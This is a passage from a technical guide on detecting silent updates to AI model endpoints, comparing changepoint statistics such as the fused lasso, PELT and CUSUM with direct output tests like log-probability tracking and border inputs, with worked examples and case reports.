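1. Run the old and new versions on the same days for a fixed period.
2. Subtract the old score from the new one each day and average the differences.
3. Subtract this average from all later scores on the new version.
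4. Record the uncertainty of the adjustment along with the series.

Because both versions of the test run on the same days, an update during the overlap moves both scores and mostly cancels in the difference between them. The overlap has to be long enough to estimate that difference well. If each version's scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 7 points, the average difference has a standard error of 7√(2/*m*) after *m* days, which is 3.1 points after ten days and 2.2 after 20. Any error in the adjustment shifts every later score, so it looks exactly like a small update on the changeover date. Running each version several times a day shortens the overlap needed.

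In its revision, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results, partly because some were no longer available. METR also found that the effect of the harness depended on the tasks. The drop in o3's estimate did not appear on the new task set, where the estimate was 116 minutes in the old harness and 119 in the new one. If the items and the harness both change, the overlap should therefore compare the complete old test with the complete new one, because adding up separate estimates for each change could give the wrong adjustment.

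### Putting different items on one scale

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can compare results from different sets of items. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *d*))).

A model with an ability of 0.32 passes 58% of items with difficulty 0 but only 46% of items with difficulty 0.5. If a test switches from the easier items to the harder ones, the pass rate falls by 12 points while the estimated ability stays at 0.32. The fused lasso can then detect shifts in ability instead of accuracy.

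Estimating item difficulties from the monitored endpoint alone leaves it unclear whether the model or the test changed. The two item sets need a link, which can be either shared items or models that take both sets. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the second approach and notes that it suits AI models particularly well, because it is rarely feasible to have every human examinee answer every question.

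In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues describe a procedure for tests that keep growing. They estimate the properties of the first items from a group of reference models, choose representative items as anchors, and hold the anchors' properties fixed while estimating those of each new set. Re-estimating everything for each new set would shift the scale, so old ability estimates could not be compared with new ones. In experiments with about 400 models, 100 anchors per dataset predicted the full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

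That is accurate enough for ranking models, but an error of 3 points at a changeover is as large as some of the updates that monitoring is meant to detect. The procedure also needs dozens of reference models, and on one of the two collections it became reliable only with about 100. For a 50-item test on one endpoint, keeping the old items or running an overlap takes much less work. Item response theory makes more sense for an organisation that already tests many models on a changing collection of items.

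A single ability score can also mislead. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An update that improved only coding would seem to raise overall ability on a test with many coding items but barely change it on a test with few.

### Adding known changes and trends to the fit

An analyst can also include a test change or a trend in the fused lasso itself. If the test changed after day *T*, let *x*_*t* be 0 up to that day and 1 afterwards. The objective becomes

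½ Σ (*y*_*t* − μ_*t* − *gx*_*t* − *st*)² + λ Σ |μ_*t* − μ_(*t*−1)|,

where *g* is the effect of the test change and *s* is the daily slope. Neither carries a penalty, so the fit can use them freely, and only the remaining jumps count as possible updates. To fix the overall levels, the analyst can set the average of *st* to zero by measuring time from the middle of the record.

If the analyst includes only the test change, this is the same as fitting the fused lasso separately on each side of day *T*. The test change cannot cause a false alarm, but the method cannot find an update on that date, because *g* absorbs it. Updates on other dates also become harder to find. If the test changes after day 30 of 60, each half has only 30 scores, and a drop in the middle of either half must be about 9.1 points to be detected with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate per half.

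Including a trend in the fit makes a step even harder to detect. A straight line can account for three-quarters of the squared variation from a step in the middle of the record, so the step has to be about twice as large to leave the same evidence. The usual λ also no longer applies, and the analyst has to simulate a new one. It is best to include a trend only when there is a reason to expect one, such as a test with many questions about current events, and to decide before looking at the scores.

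Drift may not follow a straight line. Romano and colleagues let the level vary a little from day to day and model correlation in the noise, while still looking for abrupt changes. Another option is to penalise changes in slope instead of jumps in level, which fits a series of connected lines. But *How to monitor and mitigate stair-casing in l1 trend filtering* (2014) shows that this method has a similar staircase problem when the slope changes twice in the same direction. It also fits an overnight update as a steep slope, so it suits slow drifts better than sudden replacements.

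None of these models identifies the source of a trend. A slow rollout by the provider and a slow decay of the test can produce the same line, and telling them apart requires a reference model or regraded answers.

### When an update and a test change coincide

Suppose the model and the test both change on the same night, and the level falls from 58 to 48. The monitor has scores for the old model on the old test and for the new model on the new test. To work out how much of the ten-point drop came from each change, you would also need scores for either the old model on the new test or the new model on the old test.

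If the monitor has kept the old items, harness and judge, it can still run the old test on the new model. A score level of 55 would mean that the update lowered the score on the old test by three points and that the test change accounted for the other seven. The monitor can run the old model on the new test only if the provider still offers the old snapshot. If the judge changed, the monitor can instead regrade stored answers from the old model with the new judge.

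The two routes may give different results. If the old model had a level of 50 on the new test, the test change would account for eight points and the update for two. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the test change affects the two models differently. The size of the update then depends on the test, so the monitor should state which test it used to measure the effect.

If the old test and the old model are both gone, a reference model can still give an estimate, but only on the assumption that the test change affected both models equally. The scores can't be used to check this assumption. When both alarms go off close together, Li's method reports a change in the judge and reports nothing about the system until someone has recalibrated the judge. It does not try to estimate how much each contributed to the change in scores. In 60 simulated runs on assistant answers, the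 judge became stricter and the system also became worse. The version of the method with the longest waiting period reported a change in the judge in 53 of these runs. Those reports were correct, but they missed the decline in the system.

Model updates and test changes are more likely to coincide than they would be by chance. Benchmark maintainers remove tasks because new models solve them all, and evaluators adopt new judges when providers release them. If the judge and the monitored model come from the same provider, one release can change both. A monitor can reduce the risk by using a judge from another source, changing one part of the test at a time, and scheduling those changes away from announced releases. If the two still coincide, and no scores are available for the old model on the new test or the new model on the old test, the monitor can report the date and size of the combined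 shift but can't determine its cause.

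## When another method detects updates better

For several purposes, other methods detect silent updates better than the fused lasso. Some analyse the same daily scores with different statistics. Others compare the model's outputs directly, without scoring them, which can be far cheaper and more sensitive but shows less about whether a change matters.

### A fixed charge for each jump

Unlike the fused lasso, the ℓ0 penalty charges the same amount for every jump, whatever its size. The fit minimises

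Σ (*y*_*t* − μ_*t*)² + β × (number of jumps),

where β is the charge. The name comes from the mathematical notation for counting the nonzero entries in a list, which here are the day-to-day differences in level.

With β set to 20, a flat line at 55 through the same six scores (60, 58, 62, 50, 52 and 48) has a summed squared error of 166. A single jump after day 3 reduces the error to 16 and adds a penalty of 20. No other fit has a lower total than the resulting 36. The fitted levels are 60 and 50, the averages of the scores before and after the jump. The penalty is the same for a jump of any size, so it doesn't pull the levels together. Extra steps are also less of a problem, because each one adds another 20.

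A common choice is the charge that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets when each jump counts as a level and a date:

β = 2σ² ln *n*.

In the running example, this is 2 × 49 × 4.09, or about 401.

The ℓ0 fit's advantage is clearest for brief changes. A four-day dip of *D* points in the middle of 60 days adds *D*² × 4 × 56/60, or 3.73*D*², to the squared error of a flat fit. Fitting the dip takes two jumps, which add 802 to the penalty. Without noise, the ℓ0 fit therefore keeps the dip if *D* is more than 14.7 points, whereas the threshold for the fused lasso is 39. For a drop that began five days before the end of the record, the thresholds are 9.4 points for the ℓ0 fit and 16 for the fused lasso. For a drop halfway through the record, the fused lasso is slightly more sensitive, with a threshold of 4.9 points against 5.2.

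Part of this advantage comes from the BIC penalty's higher false-alarm rate, which is nearly 10%, against 5% for the fused lasso's penalty. Raising the BIC penalty to 10σ², or 490, brings the rate below 5% but hardly changes the comparison, because the four-day dip then has to be 16 points deep to be detected.

### Finding the best fit with PELT

The ℓ0 objective is not convex, so an analyst can't find the best fit by making small improvements to a poor one. For a single series, however, there is an exact method. Write *F*(*s*) for the lowest possible total for the first *s* days, and *C*(*t*, *s*) for the squared error around the average of days *t* + 1 to *s*. If the last jump comes after day *t*, everything up to that day must itself be a best fit, so

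*F*(*s*) = the smallest value of *F*(*t*) + *C*(*t*, *s*) + β over all *t* < *s*.

Setting *F*(0) to −β makes the first stretch free. The calculation then runs forward one day at a time.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, give a faster version called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time. It permanently discards a possible last jump *t* as soon as

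*F*(*t*) + *C*(*t*, *s*) ≥ *F*(*s*).

From then on, a fit whose last jump comes after day *s* does at least as well as one whose last jump comes after day *t*.

With the six scores and β = 20, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For the first three days the best fit is flat, and *F*(3) is 8.
2. On day 4, extending the flat stretch gives a total of 83. A jump after day 3 gives 8 + 0 + 20 = 28, so *F*(4) is 28.
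3. The pruning rule now discards every possible last jump before day 3. For a stretch that starts on day 1, for example, −20 + 83 = 63, which is above 28.
4. On day 5, the method therefore compares only two possibilities, a last jump after day 3 or after day 4. Day 3 wins, with a total of 30.
5. On day 6, day 3 wins again, with 8 + 8 + 20 = 36.

PELT's pruning never changes the answer. Killick and colleagues prove that its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the record if changes keep occurring at a steady rate. Speed doesn't matter for 60 scores, since even the unpruned version makes only 1,830 comparisons, so PELT's exactness is more useful. Binary segmentation is faster, but it fixes one split before looking for the next and can miss the best combination of splits. PELT was substantially more accurate in Killick and colleagues' simulations.

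An analyst who is unsure how large a penalty to put on each change point can also see how the detected changes depend on it. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that finds the best fit for every penalty in a range, much as the fused lasso's path does for λ.

The ℓ0 fit seems the better default for dating lasting shifts in a finished record of this length, but it shares most of the fused lasso's other problems. Correlated noise and a slow decay of the test both produce false jumps, and a changed harness looks just like a changed model. A single score about 20 points below the average is also enough to create a jump if it falls at the end of a record. Requiring every stretch to last at least three days removes that last problem, and PELT can include such a rule.

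### Alarms on live scores

Both fits are designed for a finished record. For live monitoring, the classic method is the sequential CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The CUSUM used so far compares scores with the average of the whole record. Page's version compares each new score with a baseline fixed in advance, *m*, and adds up the shortfalls:

*S*_*t* = max(0, *S*_(*t*−1) + *m* − *y*_*t* − *k*).

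The monitor raises an alarm when *S*_*t* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is the shortfall that the monitor ignores each day, usually half the drop it is meant to detect. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long run of good scores from offsetting a later drop. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect improvements.

Suppose the baseline is 58, *k* is 5 and *h* is 27. If the next five scores are 50, 46, 54, 44 and 42, the sum is 3, 10, 9, 18 and then 29, which triggers the alarm on the fifth day. By a standard approximation, if the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 7 points, these settings give a false alarm about once in 1,270 days, or a chance of about 5% in any 60 days. The average detection delay is about six days for a 10-point drop and 25 days for a 5-point drop. A single fused lasso fit with 180 earlier scores took 15 days to reach an even chance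 of detecting the 10-point drop and 33 days for the 5-point drop, with no correction for repeated checks.

These figures depend on an accurate baseline. A baseline estimated from thirty earlier scores is uncertain by about 1.3 points. If it is too high by that much, false alarms are about three and a half times as frequent.

The Page–Hinkley test compares each score with the mean so far, so it needs no fixed baseline. It adds up the shortfalls, subtracting a small tolerance from each, and raises an alarm when the total rises more than a set threshold above its lowest point. AI Stupid Level applies this test to daily median scores in coding, reasoning and tool use. For coding and reasoning, the tolerance is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.30, or 1 and 30 percentage points if the scores are fractions. For tool use, the threshold is 0.50 and the rise must stay above it for three daily runs. Each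 detector starts after ten days of scores and restarts whenever the test's configuration changes. On 8 November 2026, all 75 detectors were running and none had raised an alarm.

Those constants suit that tracker's scores but not every test. With 7 points of daily noise, a tolerance of 1 and a threshold of 30 would give a false alarm roughly every two months. The running mean can also absorb an early drop. If the level falls by 3 points just after the first ten days, the total rises to only about 12 before the mean catches up, so the drop never triggers an alarm. A fixed baseline would trigger one on day 16 after the drop. The running mean is therefore convenient for new endpoints, but a fixed baseline is better once the record is long enough.

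AI Stupid Level uses a separate check for sudden collapses. Every hour it sends two fixed questions and compares the past 6 and 24 hours with the previous week. Its operators replayed old data with an artificial fall from 100 to 50, and the check caught the fall all 22 times, with a median delay of four hours.

### Why daily refitting multiplies false alarms

The false-alarm rate of a single fit doesn't apply when an analyst refits the fused lasso or PELT every morning. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) showed in *Monitoring Structural Change* that if an analyst reruns a test designed to be run once each time new data arrive, it will eventually report a false break with probability one.

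In the running example, suppose a monitor refits the growing record every day from day 60 to the end of the first year, each time with the λ that gives a 5% false-alarm rate for that length. A rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm over that period if nothing changes. Refitting only the latest 60 scores each day detects recent drops sooner but raises the chance to about 60%. The chance is lower with the growing record because each new score changes a long record very little.

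Raising λ solves the problem but makes the fused lasso less sensitive. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a 2026 workshop paper on monitoring machine-learning systems, reports the same trade-off for five other detectors. Dividing the permitted error rate among the tests reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes. Page's sequential CUSUM doesn't need such a correction, because *h* already sets how often false alarms occur over months of daily use. It is sensible to use the CUSUM to raise the alarm and then run PELT or the fused lasso once to estimate the date of the change.

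### Comparing answers instead of scores

A score reduces each answer to right or wrong. Methods that compare the answers themselves keep more information, so they can detect changes that don't affect accuracy.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. One sample comes from the endpoint today. The other comes from the same endpoint at an earlier date, or from a copy of the published weights. Their main test asks the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with up to 50 tokens per answer. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

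(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If the model has not changed, the statistic is zero on average. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples to show how large the statistic can get by chance.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical quantised or watermarked model 77.4% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights. The statistic also measures distance, which roughly indicates the size of a change. Some endpoints were further from the published weights than a different model would have been.

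The test can be much weaker in other settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) used it to look for quantised versions of smaller models and found that its power was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is no better than guessing. Two samples from the same model could also be quite far apart.

### Log probability tracking

Log probabilities are more informative than the model's output text, because a small change to the weights shifts the probabilities even if the most likely token stays the same.

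The numbers also vary between identical requests, partly because the provider processes requests in batches with other users' traffic and on different machines. A monitor therefore can't just check whether two results are equal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses this procedure:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
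2. Repeat this several times in each of the two periods to compare. The controlled experiments used ten requests per period.
3. If a token is missing from one result but present in others, give it the lowest log probability in that result.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences.
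6. Shuffle the results between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a difference this large.

To measure sensitivity, the paper introduces TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some have had between 1 and 512 steps of further training, some have lost a fraction of their weights, and some have had random noise added. The experiments used five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The paper scores methods by AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher statistic than a comparison with an unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

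| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is more impressive than the difference in accuracy. The 95% intervals for log probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap considerably. The algebra test also had an advantage over an ordinary score series. It used ten answers to each question and compared accuracy question by question, so gains on some could not cancel losses on others. A monitor that stores results by question can do the same, but each check needs 1,000 answers.

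Log probability tracking was best at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and model equality testing one in two. All three performed poorly on LoRA, a form of further training that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

In live use, the method tracked 189 endpoints at 10 providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It compared neighbouring windows of 24 results and flagged a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. This rule is strict, but nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes it missed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Two of the changes also appeared on paid and free versions of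 the same model, so the 37 are not all separate events. Another, at Chutes, probably affected only how the system turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same.

The main limitation is availability. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also stop supporting such short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

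### Border inputs

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, is similarly sensitive and needs only the model's output text. It uses border inputs, the short prompts described earlier for which two first tokens are almost equally likely.

The reason this works lies in the temperature setting. Suppose that only two tokens are in contention and that the model's internal score for token A exceeds its score for token B by *g*. At temperature *T*, the chance of A is

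1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

If the tokens are tied, the chance of A is 50% at any temperature. If a tiny update then raises *g* to 0.01, the chance of A becomes 50.2% at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice, but 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. An input that used to give both answers now almost always gives A. For a prompt with a clear favourite, a low temperature instead hides a small update, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

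To find border inputs, the monitor sends each candidate prompt three times at temperature zero. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Every later check needs only three answers per input, or 15 short requests. Three answers from a perfectly tied input will all match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so the method averages the difference from the reference over all five inputs rather than relying on one.

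On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The best text-only rival at that price reached 0.61. Model equality testing run at temperature zero reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year. B3IT also detected a single step of further training with an AUC of 0.87. The algebra questions did poorly on these subtler changes.

A live test then followed 53 endpoints for 23 days. The test counted a change when the difference from the reference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule. One case matched a public announcement. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. Chauvin points out that anyone who missed the announcement would still have been using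 the old name.

A wider search found border inputs on only 78% of 131 endpoints, and for some of those the monitor had to pay for extra reasoning text. Each model needs its own border inputs, and the monitor may have to find new ones after every update. The method also needs a temperature at or near zero, which rules out models such as GPT-6 Astra that don't let users set it.

### Fixed prompts and running bets

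*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes Stability Monitor, which avoids that set-up by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Each check, called a fingerprint, uses 800 requests with answers of a few tokens each. The monitor converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt, it then calculates the energy distance between the old and new answers, which is twice the average distance between the two sets minus the average distances within each set. It adds these energy distances up over all prompts and uses shuffling to get a *p*-value.

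A new fingerprint arrives every few hours, so the monitor faces the repeated-testing problem again. It solves this with e-values. An e-value is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however many bets there are. The monitor can therefore check the e-value after every fingerprint and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

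In controlled tests, the developers changed the model family, the model version, the software that runs the model, the precision of its weights, and the temperature. The monitor detected every change with the next fingerprint except a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. In December 2025, the monitor also flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but users may not have cared about the change. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of one model hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, so the alarms were too frequent to be useful for dating updates.

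Other features of the text can give a better clue to what changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) told different language models apart by comparing properties such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary in large sets of generated reviews, news stories and tweets. A shift in tone is easier to interpret than a shift in log probabilities, although it still doesn't show whether the answers are worse.

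A provider could also undermine any of these direct methods by recognising monitoring requests and treating them differently from ordinary traffic.

### Testing whether accuracy really fell

Paired tests compare two versions' right and wrong answers item by item. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. Both versions answer the same items. Let *b* be the number of items that only the old version gets right, and *c* the number that only the new version gets right. Items with the same result under both versions don't show which is more accurate. If the two are equally accurate, each changed item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so *b* should be distributed like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

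Suppose a model update turns eight right answers wrong and one wrong answer right on a 50-item test. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight or more of the nine going from right to wrong would be 10/512, or about 2%. Someone who saw only that the score had fallen from 58% to 44% would calculate about an 8% chance of a drop at least that large without an update.

With enough items, the test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B on 20,282 items, then again with part of its working memory stored at lower precision. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. About 850 answers changed between right and wrong, with about 60 more losses than gains, and the *p*-value was 0.025. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a standard error larger than the drop.

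This positive result is fairly weak. The paper combined its benchmarks in three ways and counted a drop as significant if any of them gave a *p*-value below 0.05, but one of the three gave 0.076. The method did pass an important check, in which the researchers reran an 8-billion-parameter model in four ways that should not affect accuracy, such as using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of items changed each time, but the test never reported a loss.

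Several conditions have to hold before an outside monitor can get such precision:

- It must have stored the old version's result on every item.
- Few items may change by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a loss of δ at the 5% level, the test needs about 6.2*f*/δ² items, where *f* is the share that change. With *f* at 4.2%, a 0.3-point loss takes about 29,000 items. In the mixed 50-item test described earlier, about 20% of items would change between two identical runs, and at that rate it would take about 137,000.
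- Nothing else may shift a whole day's results. If capacity shortages move scores by several points from one day to the next, comparing one day with another would detect the shortage. Each version then needs runs on many days.

Pairing also helps less than it seems to, because a monitor that uses the same items every day already gets this benefit in its daily average. The precision in the Llama example comes mainly from 20,000 items and nearly repeatable answers.

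Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the test by dropping items on which the model's result never changes. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness, and 5,604 of the 12,032 items gave the same result every time. Removing these items nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the items whose results changed when they compressed the model. This is reasonable for detecting compression but riskier for detecting a new model version, which can change results on items that the old version always got right or always got wrong.

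The counts can also distinguish a change in the model from a loss of accuracy. When Kübler and colleagues stored the weights and intermediate results of the 8-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision, 8.7% of items changed, far more than in the harmless reruns, but gains and losses balanced almost exactly. Tracking *b* + *c* would have detected this change, while *b* − *c* would have shown no sign of harm.

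### Ignoring changes that do not matter

A test that detects every change will eventually report some that nobody needs to act on. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* by testing whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a tolerance, ε.

The auditor first chooses a behaviour and a way to score it from 0 to 1, such as a program that rates how toxic an answer is. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and a small neural network learns from earlier answers how their scores differ. The test then uses the network to place bets like those in Stability Monitor. After each prompt, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

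(1 + φ(*old score*) − φ(*new score*)) / e^ε,

where φ is the network's output. Dividing by e^ε is like charging a fee for every bet. With ε at 0.0038, the fee is less than half a percent per prompt, but over 1,000 prompts it divides the wealth by about 45. Only a difference that wins more than the fee, on average, can reach $20.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring a change they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings (0.0038). With this tolerance, the test detected all five versions that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. It detected these versions less often as they raised the tolerance towards each version's actual distance from the original. For translation, they used the difference made by adding a few examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 with a much better translation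 model exceeded this tolerance, and the test detected the change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

This test is more useful than one that detects any change at all, but only for a behaviour that the auditor thought to score. According to the paper, it is not suited to very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that affects a few prompts. It also needs answers from the old model, so an outside auditor has to collect them before any update. The allowance *k* in Page's CUSUM is a simpler version of the same idea, since it ignores shortfalls below a chosen size.

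### Choosing a method

Direct tests detect changes much better than evaluation scores do. For a few dollars a year, they can detect a single step of further training, which the average score on a 50-item test could not reveal. But they are sensitive enough to also respond to new hardware and other changes that have little effect on users. A score shows whether the model still does the task, which is usually the reason for monitoring it, but detecting a change of 2 or 3 points takes hundreds of answers a day or months of waiting.

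Using both methods is better than choosing one, because a direct test can supply the date of a change, which is hard to find from scores alone. Suppose border inputs show a change five days ago, and the monitor has 55 daily scores from before it and five from after. An ordinary test at that date has an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point drop. The fused lasso has to search every date, so the drop must be about 19 points for the same chance of detection. Testing at the known date also removes the selection bias, because the scores weren't used to choose the date. The monitor must already be collecting scores before the alarm.

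| Purpose | Suitable method | What it needs | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date lasting shifts in a finished score series | ℓ0 fit with PELT, or the fused lasso if changes are far from the ends and from each other | a fixed test and a good estimate of the noise | whether the model or the test changed |
| Find one date shared by several score series | group fused lasso | scores on a common schedule | which part of the system changed |
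| Raise a daily alarm about falling scores | Page's sequential CUSUM, or Page–Hinkley for a new endpoint | a reliable baseline, or ten or more days of scores | the exact date |
| Notice almost any change at the lowest cost | log probability tracking | log probabilities | whether the change matters |
| Notice small changes from text alone | border inputs | a temperature near zero and a search for suitable prompts | whether the change matters |
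| Compare many hosts with one set of prompts | Stability Monitor | 800 short requests per check | whether the change matters |
| Check a host against published weights | model equality testing | a trusted copy of the model | small changes, in some settings |
| Establish that a suspected update reduced accuracy | paired item-level test | stored results for each item, and thousands of items for small losses | effects outside the test |
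| Ignore changes below a chosen size | tolerance test | a score for the behaviour and answers from the old model | changes in behaviours without a score |

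## Confirming an alarm, and what past cases show

An alarm means that the scores changed more than they usually do by chance. Before reporting a silent update, a monitor also has to show that the endpoint changed rather than the test, and that the provider had not disclosed the change. Some of the evidence disappears quickly because providers repair faults and withdraw old versions, so it is worth planning the checks before any alarm.

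### What to do after an alarm

Suppose the level in the running example seems to have fallen from 58 to 48. The cheapest checks come first:

1. Save every answer, then repeat the test four times over the next few days. The average of four runs has a noise level of 3.5 points. If the true level is either 58 or 48, a cut-off at 53 identifies the right one about 92% of the time.
2. Search the logs for failed requests and for any change to the items, harness or judge around the suspected date.
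3. Look at the reference model's scores for the same days, and have the judge regrade some stored answers.
4. Collect a number of fresh runs fixed in advance, and compare them with earlier scores that the fused lasso never used. With 20 new runs and 30 reserved scores, the difference has a standard error of 2.0 points.
5. If the endpoint is an alias, send the same items to the dated snapshot it used to point to. If only the alias has fallen, the provider has probably pointed it to another model. If both have fallen, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a safety classifier.
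6. Run a direct output test, if the monitor collected a baseline for one before the shift.
7. Write down the range of plausible dates, and only then search the provider's release notes and status page.
8. Send the provider the dates, items and answers, and ask what changed.

Failed requests can look like a loss of ability. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records a fault in the API and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lasted less than an hour on the morning of 31 March. If ten of the 50 requests had failed during the fault and the harness had marked them wrong, the expected score would have dropped from 58% to about 46%.

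Coding agents need an extra check because part of the system runs on the user's computer and may update itself. CAIS found a gap between Codex CLI and a plain command-line harness of 4% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for GPT-5. A monitor should therefore log the agent's version every day and, after an alarm, reinstall the version from before the shift. If the old score returns, the cause is the agent software, not the provider's servers.

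Analysts have to settle on the estimated change dates before they read the release notes, because a match is easy to find by chance. If a provider publishes three dated entries a month at random times, a seven-day window contains at least one of them about half the time.

Even when all these checks point to the endpoint, naming a cause usually requires the provider's help.

### Watching many endpoints and metrics

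False alarms add up quickly when a monitor tracks many series. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run the GardenBench tasks daily, in 11 suites. In August 2026, they ran 13 models on all 11 suites and three models on only the four text suites, which makes 155 series. If each series had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about eight would raise one even if no provider changed anything.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of series, *M*. In the usual formula for λ, this replaces 1.358 with √(ln(2*M*/0.05)/2). For 60 daily scores with a noise level of 7 points and a change halfway through, the results are:

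| Number of series | Chance of any false alarm without correction | Corrected λ | Drop found 80% of the time after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 73.6 | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 99.1 | 8.1 points |
| 155 | almost 100% | 113.3 | 9.1 points |

The correction costs surprisingly little. Watching 155 series instead of one raises the detectable drop by less than half.

In live monitoring with the earlier settings for Page's sequential CUSUM, one series gives a false alarm about every 1,270 days, but 155 independent series together would give one about every eight days. Raising the threshold *h* from 27 to about 52 points restores the original rate for the whole collection, but increases the average delay in detecting a 10-point drop from six days to 11.

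A regulator or newspaper about to name a company should use a correction of this kind. An analyst who only wants a list of endpoints to examine can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the series it reports. It needs a *p*-value for each series, and for the fused lasso a good approximation is 2e^(−2*x*²), where *x* is the largest absolute CUSUM divided by σ√*n*. For a permitted share *q* of false alarms, the analyst sorts the *M* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than its rank times *q*/*M*, and reports every series up to that point.

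Suppose there are 20 endpoints, *q* is 10%, and the four smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030. The limits for these ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The third *p*-value is below its limit and the fourth is not, so the procedure reports three endpoints, provided none of the other 16 *p*-values meets its own limit. If a 5% error rate were divided equally among all 20 endpoints, only one would be reported. The guarantee holds if the series are independent or have some common kinds of positive correlation.

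Another way to control false alarms is to test each alarm on fresh runs, which are needed only after an alarm occurs. If eight of the 155 series raise false alarms and each is retested at the 1% level, 0.08 false alarms remain on average.

Comparing scores across endpoints also helps identify the cause of an alarm. If scores fall on the same night for endpoints from several unrelated companies, the test is the most likely cause. If they fall for all of one company's endpoints and no others, it makes sense to check what those endpoints share before attributing the drop to any one model.

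### A two-day fault and a month's average

MarginLab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro every day. In late January 2026, it reported a statistically significant fall in the pass rate, from a baseline of 58% to an average of 54% over 655 runs in the previous month. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then said publicly that a harness fault had entered the product on 26 January and the company had rolled it back on 28 January.

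The scores were weaker evidence than the label suggests, so the statement should not be treated as confirmation of the alarm. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, which describes the tracker as it was a little later, gives thresholds of 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 runs and 2.3 for 1,400. The daily threshold is 1.96 times the binomial standard error of one day's score, so it does not account for error in the baseline.

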